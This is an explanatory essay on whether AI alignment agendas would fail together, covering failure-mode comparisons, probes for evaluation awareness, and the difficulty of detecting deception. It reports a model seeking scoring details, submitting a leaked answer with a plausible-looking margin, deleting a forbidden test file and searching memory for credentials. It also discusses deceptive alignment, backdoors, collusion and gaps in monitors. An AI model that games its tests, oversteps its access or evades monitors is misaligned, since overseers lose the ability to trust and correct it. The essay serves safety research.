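# How independent are alternative AI alignment agendas from mainstream methods and from each other?

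## What it means for research agendas to be independent

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what people intend. Researchers pursue several dozen agendas, which are research programs that differ on how to do this. The largest group works on the mainstream techniques, a single family that AI companies apply to the systems they release. Interpretability, formal verification, agent foundations and non-agentic AI are smaller agendas, and their advocates present them as ways to succeed where the mainstream techniques would fail.

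How much a variety of agendas protects the field depends on whether they would fail together. Two agendas are independent, in the sense that matters for safety, if learning that one has failed gives no reason to expect the other to fail too. They share a premise if both depend on the same assumption. If that assumption is false, both can fail, however different their methods look.

### The mainstream method and its assumptions

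Developers build the leading AI systems in four steps. The first is pretraining, in which they take a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and adjust the weights until it is good at predicting the next fragment of text in a huge collection of mostly human writing. The resulting model has absorbed a lot of information but follows instructions badly, so developers then fine-tune it on examples of the answers they want. The third step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare the model's answers, developers train a second network, called the reward model, to predict the raters' judgments, and further training shifts the first model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. The last step is behavioral testing, in which testers examine only what the model outputs or does. They give it questions and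 tasks, try to provoke it into misconduct, and report problems for developers to fix.

Each step depends on an assumption. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) points out that RLHF requires human raters to recognize good performance and the reward model to represent their preferences faithfully. Once a model's work is too difficult for the raters to judge, training rewards answers that look right to them, whether or not they are right.

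Testing relies on the test inputs resembling those the system will get after release. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car. If the car drives a million miles without the test driver intervening, that suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles, but the estimate may no longer hold if other people get used to autonomous cars and start driving more aggressively around them. Deceptive alignment is a harder problem for testers. A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training and tests because doing so helps it pursue other goals. If it can recognize features that occur only in tests, more tests of the same sort will not expose it.

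*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, Arb Research's annual survey of the field, gives a longer list of assumptions behind mainstream methods, which it estimates more than 500 full-time equivalent staff work on. According to the review, these methods rely on the assumptions that models find it hard to deceive people at the first attempt, that training does not produce a goal-seeking process inside the network, that models learn roughly human concepts, and that tuning for wanted behavior also removes unwanted behavior. The surveyors reconstructed this list, and they say they are not specialists in most of the areas and spent about two hours on each entry. A developer could reject several of these assumptions and still defend the methods.

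Defenses of mainstream methods usually start from results. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), models have become more aligned as they have become more capable, on several measures that include compliance with their written specifications, though not by enough to match the higher stakes. This is evidence about how models ordinarily behave, but it is much weaker evidence about deceptive alignment, since a deceptively aligned model would also comply during testing.

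There is also experimental evidence that the mainstream steps can fail together. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues of models with a backdoor, a flaw that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The backdoor could persist through RLHF, fine-tuning on good examples and adversarial training (training on inputs chosen to provoke bad behavior).

### Four alternatives

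Interpretability research explains a model's behavior from its internal computations. Researchers look for features, which are combinations of neurons that correspond to recognizable concepts, and trace how one feature activates another as the model produces an answer. In the April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a model asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to Austin. The long-run aim is a "brain scan" that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie or seek power. Amodei wants such a scan because "external behavior is not reliable" for detecting deceit, and testing for it is a bit like asking people whether they are terrorists. He proposes using scans alongside mainstream training, with developers alternating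 between the two.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. Dalrymple and colleagues call their version guaranteed safe AI. They want a proof that an AI system's effects stay within a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. The proof would rely on a world model, a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. They write that "approaches based only on experimental tests are insufficient" for guarantees of this strength. They point to civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, before a deeper theory of structures cut the failure rate to under 0.4 percent per decade. A proof can also cover inputs that no tester thought to try, so it doesn't depend on the tests being representative.

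Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what goal-directed agents are and how one could be safe in principle. Arb Research describes a plan in which researchers would first define what it means for an agent to be aligned in a "substrate independent way", so that the definition holds whether the agent runs on a neural network or on something not yet invented. They would then establish which conditions an aligned agent must meet and which combinations are impossible, and eventually design systems that remain safe while reasoning about themselves. One branch, Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, seeks a single mathematical theory that covers both humans and the AI systems they would want. The approach is attractive because a theorem about agents in general does not depend on test results or on future AI resembling today's.

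Non-agentic AI is AI built to predict or explain without choosing its outputs to bring about preferred outcomes. The best-known proposal is Scientist AI, from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system "trustworthy and safe by design" that would explain what it observes rather than act on the world "to imitate or please humans". The group thinks mainstream training teaches models to imitate and please. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model that learns to continue human writing could plausibly pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and that RLHF then rewards its answers for their effect on the rater. The paper proposes a training process that never selects a predictor for the downstream effects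 of its predictions, a requirement it calls consequence invariance. If the group is right, the predictor would be very unlikely to contain a hidden goal that the tests could miss.

### Why back several agendas at once

Krakovna (2017) argued for spreading research effort before most of this work existed. In *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, she reasoned that nobody knows how future advanced systems will be designed, so different teams should work "under different assumptions" to make it more likely that at least some of those assumptions are right. She sorted the research of the time by its assumptions about whether future AI would use algorithms similar to those in use then, whether researchers should define a concept such as "harm" directly or have a system learn it from human feedback, and whether the system would be one unified agent or an assembly of separately trained parts.

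Her most telling example was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on agent foundations. She called its research somewhat controversial but valued it because it relied on "a unique combination of assumptions that other groups are not exploring". By that standard, an agenda's worth depends partly on what other groups assume, so an agenda that repeats another's assumptions adds little to the portfolio, even if the research is excellent.

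The portfolio has grown since then, but its staffing is uneven. Mainstream methods have 500 or more people working on them. Arb Research estimates that 100 to 200 work on reverse engineering (the largest line of interpretability work), 10 to 100 on guaranteed safe AI, 1 to 10 on Scientist AI and three on the learning-theoretic agenda. The Scientist AI figure looks out of date, since the 2026 paper has sixteen authors, but the order of magnitude of the gap is not in doubt.

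Krakovna was hedging, in the hope that at least one team would turn out to be right. Dung and Mai start from defense in depth, the engineering practice of using several protections so that a system stays safe even if some of them fail. Suppose ten techniques each have a 0.1 probability of failing, and a catastrophe requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, it is 0.1, the same as with a single technique.

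Stacking also requires that the techniques be compatible. Interpretability tools are easy to apply to a model trained in the mainstream way, whereas Scientist AI requires new training methods, and Dung and Mai think it will take substantial empirical work to find out whether the two can be combined. They also see a use for methods held in reserve, in case current training produces, say, systems that resist being shut down. A reserve method is useful only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first.

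### Ways in which agendas depend on the same things

Interpretability researchers often check whether they have read a model correctly by looking at its behavior. Anthropic's researchers identified a feature that they took to represent the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, Amodei recounts, the model kept bringing up the bridge, even in unrelated conversations. This supports their reading of the feature, but the evidence is the model's own output. That hardly matters for a bridge, but it might matter a great deal for a feature that researchers believe represents deceit, because they had hoped to avoid relying on a deceptive model's behavior as evidence.

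An agenda can also rely on an unproven premise. Formal verification clearly does, because its proof holds only relative to a world model. If that model omits a way the system can cause harm, the proof remains valid but the harm can still happen. Scientist AI has a similar limit. Bengio and colleagues state their 2026 safety result relative to what an ideal reasoner would infer from the training data, and the result doesn't cover harms from honest mistakes due to missing data. Both agendas therefore need a picture of the world that includes the important dangers.

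Agent foundations researchers still need a way to apply their theorems to working systems. Kosoy's agenda is supposed to yield formal requirements for a training setup, but someone would still have to train a system that meets them, and today that means training a neural network. Bengio's Scientist AI departs from the usual approach but "remains within the neural-network paradigm", as Dung and Mai put it. If neural networks tend to learn something other than what their training objective specifies, that would be a problem for mainstream developers, Bengio's group and anyone trying to put Kosoy's mathematics into practice.

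Agendas can also target the same problem. The survey's website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, sorts agendas by a list of "orthodox" problems based on a 2023 post by David Dalrymple, the first author of the guaranteed safe AI paper. It places 24 agendas under "Value is fragile and hard to specify", the idea that small errors in writing down human values could be catastrophic. If the real danger lies elsewhere, all 24 would matter less. However, the website calls the list noncanonical, and the surveyors sorted the agendas, so the count may reflect their view of the field more than the researchers' own reasons for their work.

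Shared funding is easier to trace. Arb Research's survey lists the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, among the funders of several lines of interpretability research, guaranteed safe AI, Scientist AI and the learning-theoretic agenda. The last three also share a second funder, the British government's research agency ARIA. Coefficient Giving also funded the survey.

Some of the agendas share researchers. Bengio co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper and leads the Scientist AI project. The physicist Max Tegmark also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, as well as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), with Sharkey, Batson and colleagues. The 2026 Scientist AI paper has sixteen authors, four of whom list an affiliation with Arb Research, which published the survey. Co-authors may share mistaken beliefs, but co-authorship is weak evidence that they do.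 Tegmark, for example, may be hedging, as Krakovna recommended.

### Dependence without shared failure

Losing a grant can end an agenda, but unlike a false premise, it does not make a finished proof wrong or a finished predictor dangerous. Agendas may also rely on each other in daily use and still fail separately. *AI Safety* (2026) presents Scientist AI as complementary to system-level assurance, meaning checks and controls on the whole system around a model. For example, when an AI agent proposes to deploy a software patch, the predictor forecasts the likely consequences, while other parts of the system provide independent verification and operational controls. The forecast is of little use without a control that can stop the patch, and the control works better with a forecast. But if the predictor underestimates the danger, the verification step may still catch it, as long as that step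 doesn't use the predictor's estimates.

Specification and verification are more closely linked. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts them under separate headings but describes verification as "Assessing if the system works as specified". If the specification is bad, verifiers can therefore do flawless work and still approve a harmful system, even if they have never met the people who wrote the specification and have different funders.

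## Charting and computing shared failure

Suppose several agendas need the same premise, and the premise is true with probability q. If it is false, they all fail. If it is true, each agenda can still fail for reasons of its own, with probability f and independently of the rest. The probability that all n agendas fail is then

(1 − q) + q × f^n

The first term is the chance that the premise is false, and the second is the chance that the premise is true but every agenda fails anyway.

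If four agendas depend on a premise that has an 80% chance of being true, and each independently has a 50% chance of failing even if the premise is true, then all four fail with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5^4 = 0.25. Each agenda has a 60% chance of failing. Four fully independent agendas with that failure rate would all fail only 13% of the time (0.6^4), so sharing the premise nearly doubles the risk of total failure without making any single agenda more likely to fail.

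Adding more agendas that rely on the same premise helps little. A fifth lowers the probability that they all fail from 0.25 to 0.225, and even a hundred could not bring it below 0.2, the chance that the premise is false. A weak agenda that doesn't rely on the premise would lower the probability to 0.20 even if it failed 80% of the time, and it is the better addition unless it fails more than 90% of the time.

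A shared premise also makes reserve methods less reliable than they look. At the start, each of the four agendas has a 40% chance of working. Each failure is evidence that the premise is false, and once three have failed, the fourth has a 17% chance. Developers turn to a reserve after other methods have failed, so they should plan with the lower figure.

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. They hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently, but experiments found that the failures were highly dependent. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) explains why with the example of an aircraft's flight control system. Landing in turbulent wind shear is harder to program for than level flight in calm air. If one version fails, the conditions were probably hard,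 so the other version is more likely to fail too, even if the two teams never spoke. Bugs also vary in how hard they are to find, so if engineers apply one bug-finding method twice, the chance that both attempts miss a bug is the product of the separate chances plus the variance in that difficulty. A shared premise is an extreme case of varying difficulty, because if the premise is false, the task is impossible for every agenda that relies on it.

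It is easy to assume independence without noticing. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, that an overall safety assessment could be "catastrophically flawed even if no individual piece of evidence is wrong". Different pieces of research share assumptions and methods, so their errors are correlated. In the example above, someone who correctly put each agenda's failure rate at 60% and then multiplied the four rates would get about half the true risk that all four fail. Later results expose such mistakes in most fields, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that in alignment they may come to light only after developers have released a misaligned system.

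### Dung and Mai's chart

To use the formula, researchers have to know which premises the agendas share. Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah drew an early chart in 2019, *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, which links disputed hypotheses about AI to the research each one would support. One hypothesis is that current machine learning techniques will scale up to human-level AI. If they will, safety work on today's systems is more likely to stay relevant, and anyone who doubts that they will has a reason to prefer foundational research. But the chart leaves out premises that seemed uncontroversial in the field, so it can't reveal an assumption that every agenda makes and nobody questions.

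Dung and Mai made the main attempt to chart shared failure itself, in a paper released as a preprint in October 2025 and published in conference proceedings in July 2026. They knew of no earlier work devoted to the question. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all mention defense in depth in their safety documents, but Dung told Foom, a science journalism site, that there "has not been much systematic thinking" about what the principle requires in AI.

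The paper compares RLHF, Scientist AI and five other methods. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces some or all of the human raters with a model that applies written principles. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AI systems, developers train a stronger system on the combined results, and the cycle repeats. Representation engineering, the paper's example of interpretability, finds patterns of activity inside a network that are associated with concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or weakens them.

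Dung and Mai checked each method against seven conditions, asking whether the condition leaves a real chance that the method fails to provide safety. They argued each case from the method's design and from published findings:

- High cost. Developers may skip a method that makes their systems weaker or more expensive. RLHF passes because it makes products more useful anyway. Scientist AI does not, because systems trained that way would probably be less capable than mainstream ones for the foreseeable future.
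- Extreme or sudden gains in capability. A human judge might be unable to follow a debate between vastly more intelligent systems, much as a gorilla could not judge a debate between people.
- Deceptive alignment that emerges early in training. Developers apply representation engineering after a model has acquired its abilities, and by then it might be able to trick them.
- Collusion between AI systems. Under RLAIF, the model in training could collude with the model that grades it. RLHF passes because people give the feedback.
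- Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas. Experimenters produced it in models trained with RLHF, so RLHF evidently does not prevent it. Representation engineering probably could, since other researchers have traced the effect to internal representations of "evil" characters.
- Evaluation that is not much easier than the task itself. This undermines methods that train on someone's judgment of the answers.
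- Dangerous generalization. A model might learn to be honest in situations like those in training and behave quite differently elsewhere.

In the table below, "yes" means that the condition is a failure mode for the method.

| Method | High cost | Capability gains | Deceptive alignment | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
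| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| RLAIF | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

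Dung and Mai sort the methods into three groups. RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization require few extra resources, but they fail in nearly all the same conditions. This is because they build on the mainstream training sequence and need evaluation to be easier than the task. Scientist AI and iterated amplification require many extra resources but have few other failure modes. Debate and representation engineering require a moderate amount, and each works in most of the conditions where the other fails.

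They conclude that relying on the cheap methods alone is very risky. In principle they prefer Scientist AI and iterated amplification, but they doubt that private companies would accept the cost and risk falling behind, so they suggest publicly financed projects. They think Scientist AI is more practical than iterated amplification because it does not need a person to break down every task. They recommend that companies research combining debate with representation engineering. Debate would expose deceptive models, while representation engineering would still work if, for example, the debaters became too clever for a human judge. They also want more research on generalization, since six of the seven methods fail if it goes wrong.

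### How far to trust the chart

Of the two alternatives in the table, Scientist AI shares no definite failure mode with RLHF. Representation engineering has only two definite failure modes, deceptive alignment and dangerous generalization, but RLHF has both. Adding representation engineering to a model trained with RLHF would therefore help with several problems, but not with deceptive alignment, which is a major reason to look inside a model. This assessment may be too harsh on interpretability as a whole, since representation engineering is mainly a way of adjusting a model. Dung and Mai allow that a more advanced understanding of a network's workings might reveal deception, though they say nobody can guarantee it.

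The preprint's table is inconsistent with its text in places, and the published version has the same discrepancies. The table lists iterated amplification as not prone to deceptive alignment or collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four failure modes instead of two, which weakens the case for ranking it among the best. (Even by the table, it only ties with representation engineering.) For Scientist AI, the table leaves open whether capability gains are a failure mode, but the text says they are. For representation engineering, both the table and the detailed analysis include dangerous generalization as a failure mode, but the concluding discussion says it is prone to deceptive alignment "but not to the others".

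The last discrepancy affects the recommended pair, debate and representation engineering. According to the table, both fail if models generalize dangerously from their training. Good generalization is therefore a shared premise, and in the formula its probability limits how safe the pair can be. Cost also works differently from the other conditions. Representation engineering is cheap, but adding it does not make debate cheaper, and a company that drops debate to save money is left with only representation engineering.

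Comparing methods one column at a time also misses failures that arise when two conditions occur together. Suppose models are deceptively aligned and also collude. Debate then fails because the debaters cooperate against the judge, and representation engineering fails because the model tricks it. Both methods fail, even though neither condition alone would defeat both. Two deceptive models with similar goals would have reason to collude, so the combination may not be rare.

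Two later papers bear on the marks for debate. Its cost is unclear partly because developers might save money by using AI judges in place of people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) accounted for what judges believed before a debate, to isolate the debate's effect. Human judges corrected their judgments and weaker AI models did not, which suggests that developers who save money this way could lose the benefit of debate. Debate's "no" for deceptive alignment relies on proofs that honest strategies win under idealized assumptions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debate can produce the correct verdict using only accurate statements and still leave the debaters free to choose what else the transcript conveys. A debater could use this freedom to influence the judge's later decisions. Neither paper shows that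 debate fails, but both make the pair look less secure than it does in the table.

Scientist AI has the best row partly because Dung and Mai assume that it works as designed. They reason that it cannot be deceptively aligned because only an agent can be. Its "no" for dangerous generalization also depends on the lack of agency, which is meant to make misalignment impossible. Both marks could therefore be wrong at once if the trained system turned out to have agency, and Dung and Mai themselves raise the possibility that agency emerges "almost inevitably" in sufficiently capable systems. Checking a trained system for agency is itself a difficult problem.

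All 49 marks are judgments, and Dung and Mai call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". A "yes" means a non-negligible chance of failure, which could be 5% or 95%, so the table does not supply the q and f that the formula needs. Counting the marks does not rank the methods either, because one likely failure can matter more than four remote ones. Dung and Mai's choices about what to compare also made a lot of overlap likely. They looked for general failure modes, which can affect many methods, and set aside specific ones, such as the possibility that debaters find falsehoods as easy to argue for as truths. Three of the seven methods they compared are also closely related.

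The chart omits formal verification, agent foundations, safety testing and monitoring. In a footnote, Dung and Mai mention two risks of formal verification that suggest how it might have fared in the chart. The specification might be too narrow, and a provably safe system might perform too poorly for anyone to use it. They also do not ask whether the same people or funders are behind several methods.

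Arb Research's survey covers all four alternatives, but it records which problems each agenda could address, not which conditions would make it fail. It lists reverse engineering, guaranteed safe AI, Scientist AI and agent foundations under "Goals misgeneralize out of distribution", and the survey's website counts 29 agendas under that heading, more than for any other problem. The heading roughly matches the condition in Dung and Mai's last column, but a "yes" in that column marks a method that may fail if bad generalization occurs, while the survey lists agendas that could address it. Agendas that address this problem in different ways could fail separately, and one success might be enough.

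### When dependent methods complement each other

Two methods can share some failure modes and still make a good pair. The blog post *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023) argued for stacking methods before Dung and Mai did. It concedes that independence may be its weakest assumption, but adds that imperfect methods are not completely correlated either. It suggests judging a method partly by how well it covers the others' weaknesses.

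Littlewood and colleagues show that when engineers use two different bug-finding methods, the chance that both miss a bug is the product of each method's chance of missing it, plus a covariance that measures whether the same bugs are hard for both. If the bugs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the pair misses fewer bugs than two independent methods would.

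Suppose behavioral tests and an interpretability tool are both used to look for dangerous AI models. Half of the dangerous models behave well in tests but have obvious internal signs of trouble, and the other half behave badly in tests but have no obvious internal signs. Each method misses 90% of the models that are hard for it and 10% of the rest, so each misses half overall. Two independent methods that each miss half would together miss 25% of the models. These two together miss only 9%, provided that their errors are independent within each half.

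Two methods with complementary strengths can still outperform two independent methods when they share a premise. Suppose that one dangerous model in five defeats every method that shares the premise, and that the rest divide as before. Each method then misses 60% of the dangerous models, and both miss the same 27%, compared with 36% for two independent methods. But if developers use four methods, two of each type, all four miss 21%, compared with 13% for four independent methods. The shared premise matters more as developers add methods, because no method that shares it can catch that one model in five.

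The advantage also requires that both methods protect the same system and that either one alone can prevent the harm. Littlewood and colleagues thought better-than-independent results were more plausible for different checks on one program than for separately written programs. By analogy, a behavioral test and an interpretability tool applied to one model seem more likely to complement each other than a mainstream model and a Scientist AI that developers must choose between. Debate and representation engineering have roughly the right pattern in theory, but developers may not be able to use them together. Debate assumes that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, whereas representation engineering works on a model that already has its abilities. Dung and Mai knew of no leading model trained with debate.

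The comparison with software is limited because a capable, misaligned AI system might look for gaps between the methods used to detect it, which bugs do not do. *The solution to alignment is many not one* acknowledges that such a system could perhaps break every protection at once, but gives two reasons for doubting this. The system would not know exactly which protections are in place, and some protections limit its abilities, which makes the others harder to break. The first reason is weak for methods that researchers describe in public, because models can learn about them from their training data. The second is stronger, but it applies only while the limits hold.

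Littlewood and colleagues illustrated their model with data from an experiment on railway signalling software. AI researchers could do something similar with model organisms, which are AI models trained to have a known flaw. They would run several detection methods on the same model organisms and record which flaws each method missed. This would measure how often the methods miss the same planted flaws, but flaws that arise by themselves might be harder to find, or might be missed by different methods.

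## How interpretability findings are checked against behavior

The earlier example of two complementary methods assumed that some dangerous models have obvious internal signs of trouble. To recognize such a sign, researchers first have to establish what a pattern of activity inside a network means. They usually do this by reading texts and observing behavior, and to that extent interpretability depends on the kind of evidence it was supposed to improve on.

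### How an internal signal gets its name

A language model breaks text into fragments called tokens and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token.

A linear probe, the simplest interpretability tool, scores activations by how far they point in a particular direction. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a direction for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested. They wrote the direction as the average difference in activations across 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. A new prompt's score along this direction is supposed to indicate whether the model takes the prompt for a test. But the researchers chose the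 pairs by their text, so at that point they knew only that the direction separated those two kinds of wording.

A sparse autoencoder, which does not need such pairs, is a second neural network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly and looking at which words it makes the model more likely to write. If those texts are about scheming, researchers might call the feature "strategic manipulation".

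Researchers often use steering to check whether they have named a direction in a model's activations correctly. They add the direction, called a steering vector, to the activations while the model writes, and see whether its behavior changes as they would expect from the name. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration was a check of this kind.

An activation verbalizer is a copy of a language model trained to describe that model's activations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one alongside a second copy, which learned to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, so nobody has to label what the activations mean, but it does not reward descriptions for being true or even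 readable. To make the descriptions readable, the researchers first fine-tuned both copies on summaries of texts, written by a model that was given the texts but not the activations.

### A monitoring pipeline in use

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes using these tools on a leading model. The company periodically sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and searched the model's activations for signs of misconduct. Most steps relied on visible text or behavior.

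| Step | What Anthropic did | Where visible text or behavior came in |
|---|---|---|
| Choose concepts | Listed concepts such as deception, unsafe behavior, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) | People could list only the problems they had thought of or had noticed in earlier transcripts |
| Build contrasts | Used an automated pipeline to make contrasting pairs of texts | The content of a text determined its label |
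| Select features | Picked the sparse autoencoder features that matched each concept | The match depended on those labels |
| Flag transcripts | Flagged a transcript if a feature's peak reached the 99th percentile of a comparison set | Nowhere directly |
| Cluster | Had a Claude-based system group the flagged transcripts and dropped uninteresting groups, such as those where the model was only reading about the concept | The sorting depended on what was happening in the transcript |
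| Review | Filtered the groups for concerning behavior and read the worst ones | Reviewers judged what the model had done |

The pipeline is much better suited to finding familiar misconduct in places where nobody had looked than to finding a flaw from training that nobody has seen in a model's behavior. Such a flaw would not be on the list, and nobody would know which texts to contrast. One of the chosen features might still respond to it by chance, but if the transcript looked ordinary, the last two steps would probably discard that response as a false alarm.

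In one of the transcripts the pipeline found, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for information about how its work would be scored. Anyone who read that transcript would have noticed the search, so the pipeline's contribution was to pick the transcript out of a large collection.

In another case, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search query that was too broad, saw the answer, and submitted it with a margin of error chosen to look plausible. The query alone could not show whether the leak was deliberate, but no concerning features were active when the model wrote it, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the leak was accidental. This inference holds only if a deliberate leak would have activated a feature that Anthropic had already named.

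Verbalizers gave more detailed readings, but Anthropic warns that they "may confabulate details" and places more trust in a concept that a verbalizer repeats across several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that recurring claims were indeed more often true, and that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about specifics. But they could only check claims about the text the model was reading. There is no such text to check the safety-relevant claims against, because those are about what the model was internally "thinking".

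The tools also gave conflicting results. Anthropic's probe for evaluation awareness was noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's readings. When the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify, the verbalizer's output mentioned grading at about one token in ten, but no sparse autoencoder feature for grader awareness was active. Anthropic was inclined to trust the verbalizer and suspected that its autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. That may well be right, but there was no known answer to check it against.

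### What steering can confirm

In one session, Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not been given, while an "unsafe and risky code" feature was active. Amplifying the feature sharply reduced this searching rather than increasing it, because the model more often stopped and refused. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, but in that case the model went about the task by ordinary means. With some other features and tasks, slight amplification increased misconduct and strong amplification reduced it.

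Anthropic's explanation is that such features represent both a forbidden act and its wrongness, which fits the refusals. But steering is a weak test of a feature's label if researchers can keep the same label whether amplifying the feature causes more misconduct or less. The test would be stronger if they predicted the effect beforehand.

Anthropic also compared meaningful directions with controls built from harmless contrasts, such as a train arriving at a station versus leaving it. Suppressing directions related to evaluation moderately increased misaligned behavior in its audits, mainly cooperation with people trying to misuse the model. The controls had smaller effects or no statistically clear effect. This is good evidence that the evaluation directions influence behavior, but a direction can influence behavior without reliably indicating whether the model has recognized a test.

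Heidari and colleagues found that in six openly available models, their probe, at each model's best layer, ranked a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one over 70% of the time. They also had another AI model judge whether each answer showed awareness of being tested. Across individual prompts, the correlation between the probe's scores and the judge's was below 0.19. But when they steered four of the models along the probe's direction, the judge's average score rose, in some cases by more than a point on a scale from 0 to 3.

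The low correlation does not refute the probe, because the judge gave at least 93.9% of each model's answers a zero, leaving hardly any visible awareness to predict. The same pattern would appear if the models recognized tests without saying so, or if the probe measured something else. Researchers cannot tell from behavior which explanation is right, yet unstated awareness is what they most want a probe to detect.

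### Probes that follow the wording

There is direct evidence that some probes for evaluation awareness detect benchmark format instead. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a probe in a common way, by contrasting benchmark questions with ordinary chat messages. The probe classified 94.5% of chat messages as tests when they were rewritten in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, but it recognized none of the conversational prompts that stood in for informal tests.

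Devbunova then retrained the probe on data in which tests and ordinary requests each appeared in both formats, and the error on the rewritten messages fell to 7.2%. So researchers can correct a misleading contrast, at least once they know what makes it misleading. The corrected probe may still have relied on other shortcuts, since its test prompts came from the same datasets as its training prompts. The experiment also used only one model.

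Results also depend on the exact wording of the prompts being contrasted. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways to present a task as a test and six ways to present it as ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs around identical tasks. Across four models from one family, differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in their scores. Larger models appeared much more aware of being tested than smaller ones with some wordings, and much less aware with others. Two published studies had disagreed about how this awareness changes with model size, and Noël reproduced both results by changing only the wording.

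The problem is with the measurement, and Noël does not conclude that models are unaware of tests. Averaging over many wordings would fix part of the problem by making comparisons between models much better, whereas scoring each probe on more test items would barely improve them.

### The shortage of confirmed deception

For deception, even a careful contrast would be hard to build. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that a detector needs examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They worry about strategic deception, in which a system says something because of the false belief it will create. They compare it with a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. To tell which, one would have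 to watch what the dog does with a skeptical owner.

The same question arises with language models. Researchers often get a model to lie by putting it in a fictional scenario, but the model may only be playing a part. Prompts can also change what a model appears to believe. When the three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, told Gemini that it was a different model called Qwen, it kept claiming to be Qwen so firmly that they thought its belief had changed. If so, its false statements about itself were honest mistakes.

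Some models write out an intention to deceive in their visible reasoning, which makes deceptive examples easy to label. But a detector trained on those examples might respond only to deception that a model puts into words, which researchers could already find by reading. It might then miss a future model that deceives without writing anything down.

Model organisms are another source of examples, since their developers know what flaw they tried to train in, though not always what the model learned. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may have learned only an automatic response to the name. To find out whether training has given a model a particular belief, developers mostly question it and watch what it does, and they lose much of that evidence if they also train it to hide the belief. A detector's score on model organisms therefore partly measures its agreement with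 labels that came from behavior.

### Evidence that does not start from labels

A tool developed on visible behavior could still work when behavioral tests fail. For example, a probe trained on lies that people can verify could catch deception that no behavioral test reveals, provided that the hidden deception resembles the known lies inside the network. Behavioral tests depend on a different assumption, that the model acts in the test as it would elsewhere, and either assumption could be true while the other is false.

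Smith and colleagues accept that detectors may generalize in this way, noting that a steering vector from a single pair of prompts can control a model reasonably well. But they object that nobody can currently test whether a detector works on strategic deception. Without such a test, a company would find it hard to justify pausing the release of a well-behaved model because a detector flagged it.

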